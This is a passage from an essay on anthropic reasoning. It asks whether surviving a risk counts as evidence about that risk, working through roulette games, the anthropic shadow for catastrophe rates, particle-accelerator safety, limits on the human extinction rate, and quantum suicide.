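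In the imaginary version, the agent never stops existing, so it can observe every outcome. It can treat "I still have choices" as an ordinary observation that might have turned out otherwise, and update on it by Bayes's rule. Since the best plan is the same in both versions, the mortal agent should act on the same probabilities. An agent that ignores its survival as evidence is therefore following a plan it would have rejected in advance.

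A forecasting game shows what ignoring survival can cost. A coin either always lands on zero or lands on zero and one equally often, and the two possibilities are equally probable. Before each toss you state a probability p that it will land on one. If the result is x, a friend of yours receives

1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

points. This formula gives the highest average score to a forecaster who states the correct probability. If the coin lands on one, you die, but your friend keeps the points.

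After the coin has landed on zero seven times, you would still think it equally likely to be either kind if you ignored your survival, and you would forecast one with probability 1/4. Counting your survival as evidence makes the odds against the fair coin 128:1 and lowers the forecast to 1/258. If you chose this forecast before the game began, 1/258 would give you the highest average score. Choosing 1/4 instead would lower your average score across all games, including those that end earlier, by about 30 points on this forecast alone.

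The usual way to show that someone's probabilities are inconsistent is to construct a set of bets that they would accept and be certain to lose. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* points out that this fails when one outcome is the bettor's death, because nobody is left to bear the loss. It works again if the bettor cares about something that outlasts them, which is why the example includes a friend. The comparison with a powerless agent has the same limit, since it assumes that the agent gives outcomes after its death a definite value. It would not apply to an agent that left those outcomes out of its calculations, because that agent would have a different aim.

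One could also object that real death does hide an outcome, whatever happens in the imaginary version. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* answers with an example in which you take one of two roads through a wood, knowing that someone may have tampered with one of them, and come out safely. If there was a booby trap, it must have been on the other road. You would reason the same way about a roadblock or a stretch of road painted bright pink, although neither would have killed you.

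Now suppose the trap kills slowly, so that anyone who sets it off has time to realise what has happened. At that moment there is a living observer on either road, and both should update in the ordinary way. If death made a difference, the traveller on the safe road would have to change their probabilities later, when the other traveller would have died. If the trap took five days to kill, the safe traveller would have to wait five days to make the change, and would have reason to ask what medical care the victim would have received. It is hard to believe that the victim's medical care matters to whether the road was dangerous.

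### Why a willing player never stops

The update is valid, but it cannot help a player who was wrong to start the vase game. Each empty chamber shifts belief towards smaller values of n, and playing earns more when n is smaller. The average winnings from playing on therefore never fall, while the vase is still worth V. If playing was the better choice before the first round, it remains so after every round the player survives. The player also gains nothing by planning to stop after a few rounds, because each round looks at least as safe as the one before.

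The argument extends beyond revolvers and particular numbers to any case where the risk per step is constant, the agent observes only its survival, and the alternative to continuing has a fixed value. In such cases the too-late claim is therefore a theorem, even though the no-evidence claim is false.

Suppose the vase is worth $20 and the player initially thinks the gun is equally likely to hold one bullet or five. Playing looks better because its expected value is $26. But if the gun holds five bullets, the player earns $2 on average and should have taken the vase. In that case, five players in six lose the vase on the first shot. The sixth becomes more confident that the gun holds one bullet, and values playing on at $42.

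This is consistent with I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews the proof, which Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated decades earlier. Evidence has a positive value in this sense only if it might change what the agent does. A player who was willing to play is still willing after an empty chamber, and a player who is shot has no decision left to make. The evidence is also not free, because collecting it puts the vase at risk.

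A player who looked inside the drum and learned n would play if there were one bullet and take the vase if there were five, for an average of ($50 + $20)/2 = $35. The information is therefore worth up to $9 to a player who would otherwise earn $26, but the player cannot learn it in time by playing.

In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) proves a counterpart for losses that the learner survives. A walker repeatedly chooses between crossing grass that may hide a snake and making a long detour. The bite is painful but not lethal, and only crossing reveals whether a snake was there. De Lara shows that a walker who maximises expected discounted payoffs switches at most once, from crossing to the detour, and only after a bite. A safe crossing always makes the next one at least as attractive. If the bite were lethal, a walker who began by crossing would never switch to the detour, because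 only a bite could make him switch and it would kill him.

The walker can also be too cautious. If he refuses to cross from the start, he never learns anything, even if snakes are rare. If he gives up after some bites, bad luck may have made his estimate of the risk too high, and he never corrects it because he never crosses again. When the snakes are lethal, he can still make the first mistake but not the second, because the first bite kills him.

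### Changes that let a player stop

A player who was willing to start may be right to stop later if the risk grows over time. The simplest way to make it grow is to spin the drum only once, at the start. A single bullet then has a 1/6 chance of being in the first chamber, a 1/5 chance of being in the second if the first was empty, and so on. After five empty chambers, it must be in the sixth.

In a subtler version, the gun starts with one bullet and the drum is spun every round, but before each later round somebody tosses a coin and secretly adds another bullet if it lands heads. The player knows this rule but never sees the tosses. Surviving is now evidence that fewer tosses landed heads.

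| Round | Risk if the player ignores survival | Risk if the player counts survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| 7 | 66.4% | 50.3% |

If the reward and the vase are both worth $10, a round is worth playing as long as the risk of breaking the vase is below 50%. A player who ignores survival stops after four rounds, and one who treats it as evidence about the risk stops after six. Updating on survival is valid here, and it is also useful, because players whose vase is still intact after four rounds forgo about $1.50 each on average by stopping there.

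But even this player learns nothing during the game that they could not have foreseen. Survival is the only thing they can observe, so they can work out before the first shot that six rounds is the right number to play. They stop because they know about the coin. A player who wrongly believed that nobody was adding bullets would see the same empty chambers and never stop.

Blank cartridges give the player something to observe besides survival, though this does not always help. Suppose exactly three chambers are loaded with new cartridges each round, and an unknown share b of all cartridges are blanks. The player earns R only for an empty chamber. The chamber is empty with probability 1/2, holds a blank with probability b/2, and holds a live round with probability (1 − b)/2. A round is worth playing if R is greater than (1 − b)V. If the vase is worth 1.8 times the reward, b must be above 0.444.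 A player who considers every value of b equally likely initially expects b to be 0.5 on average, and so should play.

Suppose the first chamber is empty. Half of all players find an empty chamber whatever b is, so this is no evidence about b. Under the full likelihood the average of b stays at 0.5 and the player should continue. A player who takes survival as given instead divides 1/2 by the probability of surviving the round, (1 + b)/2, and gets a likelihood of 1/(1 + b). This favours small values of b, so the average falls to 0.443 and the player quits. The update seems to supply the warning that was missing from the original game, but it is invalid. Hearing a blank would not justify stopping either, since it raises the average to 2/3.

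If the player instead knew the share of blanks but not the number of cartridges, firing a blank would be a warning. A blank would be five times as probable with five cartridges in the drum as with one, so this non-fatal event could persuade a willing player to stop.

The most direct change is to let the player keep playing after a loss. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies firms that try a new machine with an unknown failure rate and can return to an older, more predictable one. While the new machine runs without trouble, the firms grow more confident in it and move further from giving it up. In the simplest case, a good machine never fails, so the first breakdown proves that the machine is bad and the firms switch back permanently.

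Being able to switch back makes much larger risks reasonable. Suppose a bad machine breaks down once a year on average, each breakdown costs $2, the old machine costs $1 a year, and a single firm discounts future costs at 10% a year. If the firm had to commit to one machine permanently, it should choose the new one only if the probability that the new machine is bad is below 50%. Keller and Rady's formula implies that a firm that can switch after the first breakdown should try the new machine at any probability up to about 92%. If the machine is bad, the firm pays for one breakdown and then returns to the old costs. A firm that the first breakdown would destroy could never use the option to switch.

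## Estimating catastrophe rates from Earth's past

Geologists can count past supervolcano eruptions and asteroid impacts from the ash and craters they left. None of these events ended the line that led to humans, because if one had, no humans would be here to count it. People who believe in an anthropic shadow think the count therefore underestimates how often such catastrophes happen.

### The claimed underestimate

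Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start with a single period, such as a million years. A catastrophe happens in that period with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. People who are alive at the end either had no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or lived through one, which has probability PQ. For a survivor, the probability that there was a catastrophe is therefore

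PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, P is 0.5, Q is 0.1, and the catastrophe is an eruption like the one at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and life survives on 50 of them. So 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 1/11 as the probability of an eruption would underestimate the true value of 1/2 by a factor of 5.5.

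The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. When Q is zero, survivors never find the catastrophe in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past frequency of an event certain to kill everyone gives us no reliable estimate of its probability, which is the no-evidence claim applied to a species.

They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if the rates are uncertain and estimated mainly from Earth's own record. Supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts are their main examples. The chance of a collision with a black hole is different, because astronomers can estimate it by surveying our part of the galaxy.

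They plot known impact craters by size and age as a possible illustration. The plot has no large, recent craters, and they point out that nobody could ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years. But these craters would also be missing if very large impacts were rare. A commenter in *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, an online discussion of their work, redrew the plot and found no sign of a shadow. The redrawn plot had a crater in the supposedly empty corner and, if anything, more medium-sized craters from recent times, perhaps because geologists have better records of newer impacts.

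### From the record to the rate

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but not the conclusion. He imagines a world with one person in each generation. A supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack lives in a late generation. He knows Q, can count the past eruptions, and wants to estimate P.

Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in the past eleven generations. He might estimate P at about 1/11, the observed frequency, or he might multiply that frequency by 5.5 and get 1/2. The table shows how probable his evidence is under each value of P.

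| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven generations | 39.1% | 0.14% | 281:1 for P = 1/11 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9:1 for P = 1/2 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72:1 for P = 1/11 |

The first row shows Thomas's first step, that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare. The second row shows his second step. Survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions, so once Jack has taken his survival into account, finding an eruption points to a rate higher than the observed frequency. Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow attend to this second effect, which is real, but neglect the first.

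Together, the two effects give odds of 72:1. They cancel in the sense that Jack would have got the same odds by ignoring survival and treating eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses. One head in eleven tosses is 72 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 1/11 of the time as with a fair one. With a longer record, both effects become stronger, and Jack becomes more confident that P is close to the frequency he observes.

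The algebra shows why this always happens. The probability of k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal, is

(number of ways to place k eruptions in n generations) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

Everything before Q^k is the formula for an ordinary coin. The last factor is the chance of surviving k eruptions. It does not contain P, so once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal. Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula, in other letters, when they extend their model to several possible catastrophes. They plot an example with two catastrophes in four periods, where the formula is highest at the observed frequency, P = 1/2, for any fixed Q above zero.

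The factor of 5.5 applies to someone who already knows that P is 1/2 and that life has survived. That person should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of the generations. Jack knows the frequency and needs P, which he cannot find simply by reversing that inference. Thomas compares this reversal to base-rate neglect in medicine. A patient may test negative on a very accurate test and still probably have the disease, if there were strong enough reasons beforehand to think so. Life has lasted to Jack's generation, which gives him a strong reason to think that P is low before he counts any eruptions.

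Counting planets gives the same answer. Suppose that half of a million planets have P = 1/11 and the other half have P = 1/2. After eleven generations, about 19,300 of the low-risk planets and 270 of the high-risk ones will have survivors who find exactly one eruption in their past. Survivors on the 270 high-risk planets will badly underestimate their risk if they use the observed frequency of 1/11. But if all survivors multiplied that frequency by 5.5, those on the 19,300 low-risk planets would overestimate their risk instead.

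### Skies that change colour and dogs that bark

A hypothetical planet where catastrophes never kill anyone can test the reasoning behind the shadow. Each catastrophe there has some chance of turning the blue sky permanently green, and after a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants should not raise the catastrophe rate they estimate from their record just because planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average. They have counted the catastrophes, and given that count, the chance that the sky is still blue does not depend on the rate.

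In Thomas's example, Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog Gemma gets excited by portraits, and each time she sees heads there is a known chance that she barks. She never barks. Because Jacob has counted the heads himself, her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, though it would be evidence of few heads if he had not watched the tosses.

One objection is that the people on the planet could have seen a green sky, and Jacob could have heard a bark, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. To make the planet case match extinction, suppose that someone chooses a world to show to a viewer outside the universe, and discards every world with a green sky until they find one with a blue sky. The viewer was bound to see a blue sky, so the colour is not evidence, and the right likelihood is conditional on a blue sky. Only the second row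 of the table would then count, and one catastrophe in eleven periods would favour the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.

The calculation is correct for that viewer but doesn't apply to Jack, because nobody kept drawing worlds until one turned up with Jack alive in it. If there is only one Earth, the chance that anybody would still be alive on it was 39% at the low rate and 0.14% at the high one. If Jack took life's survival for granted when learning from past eruptions but not when planning for the next, he would make the same mistake as the player who survives a round with one gun and switches to the other.

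### An observer on Mars

Thomas addresses the same objection with a second observer, Jill, who lives on Mars in the same generation as Jack. Her existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth, so she could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's history. Instead, she learns how many eruptions there have been and that none was fatal. Thomas thinks she should reason as Jacob does and conclude that P is close to the observed frequency.

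Suppose Jack and Jill tell each other everything they know. Both then know the number of eruptions, the value of Q, and that one Earthling and one Martian are alive in this generation. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only relevant thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack. Whatever P is, the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, and Thomas sees no reason why "I am Jack" should be more probable for some values of P than for others. So Jack should have the same beliefs about P as Jill.

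Jack might reply that, unlike Jill, he can know without looking that there was no fatal eruption, because otherwise he would not exist. Thomas answers that Jack has to find out too. Jack can rule out a fatal eruption because he has learned that he lives on Earth and that life there can't restart after one. Before he learned where he lived, he might have lived on Mars for all he knew.

The step from Jacob to Jill is easier to dispute. A fatal eruption, unlike a barking dog, reduces the number of people who will ever live. Under some rules for reasoning from one's own existence, such as SSA, that number matters, so Jill might have to adjust her estimate. Thomas thinks that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that it would be unfortunate if estimating a coin's bias required a theory about how the tosses affect the size of the population. He expects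 readers to disagree here. But any such adjustment would apply to Jill as well as Jack, although no fatal eruption would have prevented Jill from existing. It would therefore result from the size of the population, not from the fact that some histories leave Jack with nothing to observe.

### A net made for the pond

The anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from the analogy of a fishing net that catches only large fish. Thomas replies with a second version of the story, in which Sarah's net still has six-inch holes but she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, but she learns a great deal about small fish in the second and almost nothing in the first. So the fact that she could not have had different data does not determine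 what her data show.

Jack knows that he lives in the nth generation and that there were no eruptions before him. If eruptions are always fatal, the second fact follows from the first. But the first is still evidence about P, because a world with frequent fatal eruptions would probably not have had an nth generation. It is like the net in Kotzen's example, which is evidence about the pond because the assistant chose it to suit the pond.

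Survivorship bias in medicine can mislead in the same way. If David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns little from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100, he would have good evidence about the diet. Thomas uses these cases to show that the matter cannot be settled by analogy without a calculation. He does not claim that either case matches Jack's exactly.

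For events that are always fatal, Thomas therefore reaches the opposite conclusion from Ćirković and colleagues. Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is probably too low, but only in the way that zero is probably too low an estimate of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times. With a uniform prior, Jack's estimate of P after n generations is 1/(n + 2), the same as for the lone agent under the lamp.

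### Many planets, and other objections

As in the model of the Cold War, the shadow is harder to dismiss if many inhabited planets share the same unknown rate. A survivor whose reference class includes only people at the same point in their planet's history gets the full shadow, with odds of 3.9 to 1 in favour of P = 1/2 in the example above. The method of Brewer and colleagues, which also counts people in earlier generations, gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the low rate if no planet's history lasts longer than eleven generations. These odds are lower than the 72 to 1 for a single planet because, as in the doomsday argument, a low rate also means more people whom one might have been.

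Readers of Thomas's argument have also asked why Earth's safe history should be evidence of safety, when most planets cannot support life and we do not infer from our own that most can. Earth's history is evidence about the Earth. If planets differ in how often catastrophes strike them, survivors will mostly live on the safer ones, and each is right to think its own planet fairly safe but would be wrong to assume that other planets are equally safe. The distinction matters less when the hazard comes from the laws of physics, which are presumably the same everywhere.

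Another objection is about decisions. A player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and a red ball means extinction. After some rounds, the player must choose between drawing again and taking a fixed 10% risk of extinction. Everyone who reaches this choice has seen no red balls, so a player who trusts the record of a long game will always draw again, whatever is in the jar. It may seem wiser to ignore such a predictable record and keep one's initial estimate of the jar's contents.

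Suppose a jar is equally likely to have 2% or 28% red balls, so the initial estimate is 15%. If 1,000 players start with each type of jar, about 817 with the safer jar and 37 with the more dangerous one survive ten draws. If all the survivors keep the initial estimate, they take the fixed risk and about 85 die. If they all update on their survival, they draw again and about 27 die. The 37 with the more dangerous jar make the wrong choice by drawing again, but the updated estimate already accounts for how few of them there are.

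A player could also keep the probabilities unchanged and weight each jar by the chance of being alive to choose. The weights would again be 817 to 37, so the choices would be the same.

### Particle accelerators and the age of the Earth

Physicists encountered this problem when they considered whether a particle accelerator could destroy the planet. One fear was vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays collide at far higher energies, and the Earth and Moon have survived these collisions for about 4.5 billion years.

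Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that arguments from the Earth's survival give a false sense of security. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region it had not yet reached. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats the failure to account for this as a real flaw in the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and repaired the flaw.

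They correct for this by using evidence that they consider free of selection. For black holes and strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself), they look at objects whose destruction would not necessarily have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This method does not work for vacuum decay, which would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them.

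For vacuum decay, they use when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, few regions would survive for long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. They take an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t, multiply it by the probability that a region survives until then, e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes, and rescale the result to add up to 1. A smaller τ makes it less likely that an observer's planet formed as late as ours. That probability falls below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They conclude that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Natural collisions should trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so they put the annual risk from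 accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

Thomas thinks this method discards the best evidence. It assumes that observers evolved and uses only their planet's late formation as evidence. But we also know that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, and the probability of that is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. This probability is below 5% when τ is less than about 4.5 billion years, a stronger limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. The same formula gives about 3 billion at the 1% level and 2 billion at the 0.1% level. Once we count the whole period without decay, the date of the Earth's formation adds no information about τ, because the model assumes that when planets form does not depend on τ. If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were justified in counting the Earth's survival as evidence.

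In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent raises another objection to the calculation, which is that most catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. An asteroid that crossed our part of space ten billion years ago could not have destroyed the Earth, because the Earth did not exist yet. Planets that formed early and planets that formed late therefore have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the formation date is no evidence about the rate. In the extended version of their argument, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier draft, and they rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also have prevented later planets from forming.

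Kent also disputes the figure of one in a trillion. The Brookhaven report noted that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, natural disasters might be only ten times as frequent as those caused by accelerators, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion a year. He does not find even one in a trillion obviously reassuring. With six billion people alive, it amounts to an expected 0.006 deaths a year, not counting future generations, and he thinks this is far more than the standards for radiation and similar hazards would allow.

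### How long humans have lasted

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses only the age of our species, not a list of separate hazards. If natural causes bring a constant extinction rate μ per year, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt), the continuous form of (1 − h)^n. The paper takes *Homo sapiens* to be at least 200,000 years old and identifies the rates that would make surviving that long far less probable than it would be under a negligible rate.

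| Survival counted | How improbable survival would be at the limit | Upper limit on annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 |

These are limits, not posterior probabilities. As Thomas notes, someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still conclude that the rate exceeds these limits.

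Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then consider whether selection has distorted the record. A species must develop something like language, writing and science before it can study its own past. If that takes a long time, every species that can study its past will have survived for a long time, however dangerous its world. They therefore calculate the likelihood of our track record given that our species became able to observe it, using four models of how long this ability takes to develop.

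In the first model, the ability arises by a single chance step that is equally likely in any year. The correction is small, even if the step would normally take billions of years. The limit of 1 in 14,000 rises to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 53,000. This is because a species in a very dangerous world would have to gain the ability early, before it died out. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and the step normally takes a million. The few species that take the step before dying out do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their histories are short. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence against such a high extinction rate. Two other models, one in which the step becomes more likely over time and one that requires several steps in a row, give similar results unless they make an early arrival almost impossible.

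In the fourth model, every species takes the same time to become an observer, say 200,000 years, so one that has only just done so can learn nothing about its extinction rate from having survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, a species has only about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who considers that much luck possible can hardly rule out that a species might develop science early, which would take less luck. They add that the timing does not look fixed, since signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

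Thomas thinks that they did not need to reject it. Their correction takes for granted that humans became observers at some point, although this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. It also leaves out something we know, which is that humans became observers within the 200,000 years. If we include both facts, the likelihood is

(chance of becoming an observer within 200,000 years, if the species lasts that long) × e^(−200,000μ)

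The first factor does not depend on the extinction rate in any of the four models. The second is the likelihood that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started with, so all their original limits hold, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. Thomas therefore disagrees with them much more about the reasoning than about the numbers, which differ seriously only in a model that neither side needs.

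Other species provide a check on the limit of 1 in 14,000. Estimates of the mammal extinction rate go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record. Both imply rates well below the limit, and the record of extinct mammals does not depend on our survival in the way that our own history does.

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the figure of 1 in 870,000 but repeats risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that it ignores how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. An eruption that scattered bands of hunters survived could do more damage to people who depend on global trade.

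They also report that estimates for particular hazards still span wide ranges. Eruptions on the scale of Toba may happen anywhere from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. More recent evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as was once thought. The best figures for asteroids now come from tracking them rather than from studying craters. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of those more than a kilometre across, and put the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. An anthropic shadow could not bias that estimate, because it is based on asteroids that are still in space.

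### When Q is known

For a single planet where Q is known, Thomas's argument seems to me to show that the observed frequency needs no correction for survival, and that correcting it can badly distort the estimate of extinction risk. The chance of extinction in each period is P × (1 − Q). With one eruption in eleven periods and Q at 0.1, using the observed frequency as P gives 8.2%. Multiplying that frequency by 5.5 first gives 45%.

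Unlike the agent under the lamp, a species in this position can raise its estimate of the risk while still alive. With a uniform prior on P, eleven periods without an eruption give an estimated extinction risk of 6.9% for the next period. One survived eruption in those eleven periods would raise this to 13.8%, and three would raise it to 27.7%. The claim that a living agent can never raise its estimate therefore fails for catastrophes that sometimes leave survivors. A species that initially underestimated the risk from volcanoes might correct its estimate in time to prepare.

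It would need to be lucky, since only one species in a thousand survives three eruptions when Q is 0.1. It would also need to know Q, because the risk of extinction depends on how deadly eruptions are as well as how often they happen, and counting them shows only how often. As Q approaches zero, fewer survivors have any eruptions to count. At zero none do, so they have only their prior and how long they have lasted.

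## Quantum suicide and quantum immortality

The estimates so far assume that a fatal event either happens or does not. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a random quantum event occurs, so anyone exposed to one has a successor who survives. Some physicists and philosophers have concluded from this that a person should never expect to die. If they are right, an agent can put its risk of dying at zero without any record of survival.

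### Many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which can combine states that seem to exclude each other, such as spin "up" and spin "down". Anyone who measures the spin still gets a single result. The traditional view is that the measurement makes the wavefunction collapse at random into one of the two states. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that it never collapses. On his account, the wavefunction after the measurement contains both an observer who saw "up" and an observer who saw "down". They are in different parts of it, called branches, which soon stop affecting each other. Each branch has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Under the Born rule, the weight of a result is the probability an experimenter should assign to it, though philosophers dispute what probability can mean if every result occurs. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*,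 points out that after many measurements in which "up" and "down" have equal weight, almost all branches contain an observer who saw "up" about half the time and to whom the results look random.

### The quantum gun

The physicist Euan Squires described quantum suicide in a 1986 book, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal published versions of it in 1987 and 1988. The best-known version is Tegmark's, which appeared in a journal in 1998. In it, a "quantum gun" measures a particle's spin each time somebody pulls the trigger. The gun fires if the result is "down" and only clicks if the result is "up". The experimenter first has her assistant pull the trigger ten times with a sandbag in front of the gun, and hears a random mixture of shots and clicks. She then takes the sandbag's place.

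If the wavefunction collapses, the experimenter should expect to hear a click or two at most and then nothing. Tegmark argued that under many worlds, exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after each pull of the trigger, and that observer hears a click. She should therefore expect ten clicks with certainty. After hearing them, she could reject collapse with 99.9% confidence, because her chance of surviving ten pulls under collapse was only 1 in 1,024.

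The gun resets after each shot, so ten shots produce 1,024 branches of equal weight. As *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) explains, the observer is alive in only one of them. In the other 1,023, the assistant finds that he has killed her. Tegmark accepted that she could convince herself in this way that the many-worlds interpretation is true, but could never convince anyone else.

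People often conflate three claims about this experiment. The expectation claim is that the experimenter should expect only to survive. The confirmation claim is that her survival would be evidence for many worlds. The harmlessness claim is that the gun therefore poses no danger to her. In the most detailed recent defence, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) treats expecting to survive and explaining a past survival as separate questions. Someone could accept the expectation claim without the confirmation claim, or the reverse.

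### Whether survival confirms many worlds

Suppose a physicist spends an hour in a sealed box with a radioactive nucleus that has a half-life of one minute. If the nucleus decays, a device kills the physicist instantly. The nucleus has an even chance of lasting each minute, so its chance of lasting the hour is 2^(−60), or about one in 1.15 billion billion. If the wavefunction collapses, this is the probability that the physicist survives. Under the many-worlds interpretation, it is the total weight of the branches where the physicist survives.

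The physicist comes out alive. What this is evidence for depends on how one describes it.

| Description of the evidence | Probability under collapse | Probability under many worlds | Odds on many worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some branch contains a survivor | 2^(−60) | 1 | 1.15 billion billion to 1 |
| This observer is in a branch with a survivor | 2^(−60) | 2^(−60) | 1:1 |

Under collapse there is only one branch, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Someone who gave many worlds a 1% probability before the experiment would be practically certain of it afterwards under the first description, but would still give it 1% under the second.

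PBS Space Time's *Does Quantum Immortality Save Schrödinger's Cat?* uses the first description. In its example, a physicist who survives a device connected to 100 atoms, each with an even chance of decaying, has "very good evidence" for many worlds. The philosopher David Papineau, who accepts many worlds, argues for the second description. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau, 2004), as O'Brien reports, he argues that a survivor learns not only that there is a survivor but that she is that survivor, and that many worlds does not make this any more likely.

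A harmless experiment supports Papineau. If someone tosses a quantum coin sixty times and records the results, that exact sequence had a probability of 2^(−60) under collapse, while under many worlds some branch was certain to contain it. If "some branch contains this result" were the right description of the evidence, any sequence of sixty tosses would confirm many worlds as strongly as surviving an hour in the box, which nobody accepts.

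O'Brien replies that an observer who sees "up" after an ordinary measurement learns something because she might have found herself seeing "down", whereas the physicist could not have found herself dead. "I am the survivor" is therefore a tautology, and the physicist's only evidence is that there is a survivor.

But the firing squad example showed that an outcome nobody could have observed still affects the likelihoods. O'Brien's reply requires a reference class that contains only survivors, the same restriction that the no-evidence claim needed when there were many worlds. If the class contains everyone who enters such a box, the proportion who come out alive, counted by weight, is 2^(−60) under either interpretation.

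The confirmation claim also implies that people who share all their information can still disagree. Suppose the physicist comes out and tells her assistant everything. He was outside the box, so he has successors in every branch. Seeing her alive has a weight of 2^(−60) for him under either interpretation, so he should not change his mind about many worlds. If she is now certain of it, they disagree by a factor of more than a billion billion.

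### Mallah's count

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, counts observers to argue that surviving quantum suicide does not confirm many worlds. He defines a branch's "measure" as the amount of conscious experience in it, which he takes to be proportional to the branch's weight. The effective probability of an observation is the measure of people who make it, divided by the total measure of people. Suppose 200 out of 10 billion people each face one shot from a quantum gun that kills with probability 1/2. With a single world, about 100 of them survive. Under many worlds, half of the measure of the 200 remains. Either way, the effective probability of being a survivor is about 100 in 10 billion, so surviving does not favour either theory.

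Mallah allows one exception. If the experimenter were the only observer who ever existed, surviving many shots and living for a long time afterwards would be some evidence for many worlds, because in a single world the experimenter would probably have died, leaving no observers.

The evidence would be weaker than one might expect. Suppose this lone observer lives for a time A before the experiment and, if she survives, a time B after it, and that she reasons as if the present were a random moment of conscious life. Let p be the chance of surviving. The likelihood of any particular moment after the experiment is p/(A + B) with one world and p/(A + pB) under many worlds. When p is tiny, the second is larger by a factor of about

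1 + B/A

If the experimenter lives thirty years before the experiment and would live thirty more after surviving it, survival only doubles the odds on many worlds, even if the chance of survival, p, is 2^(−60). This advantage disappears under SIA, which favours theories with more observers, provided that observers should be counted by measure.

### The parallel with fine-tuning

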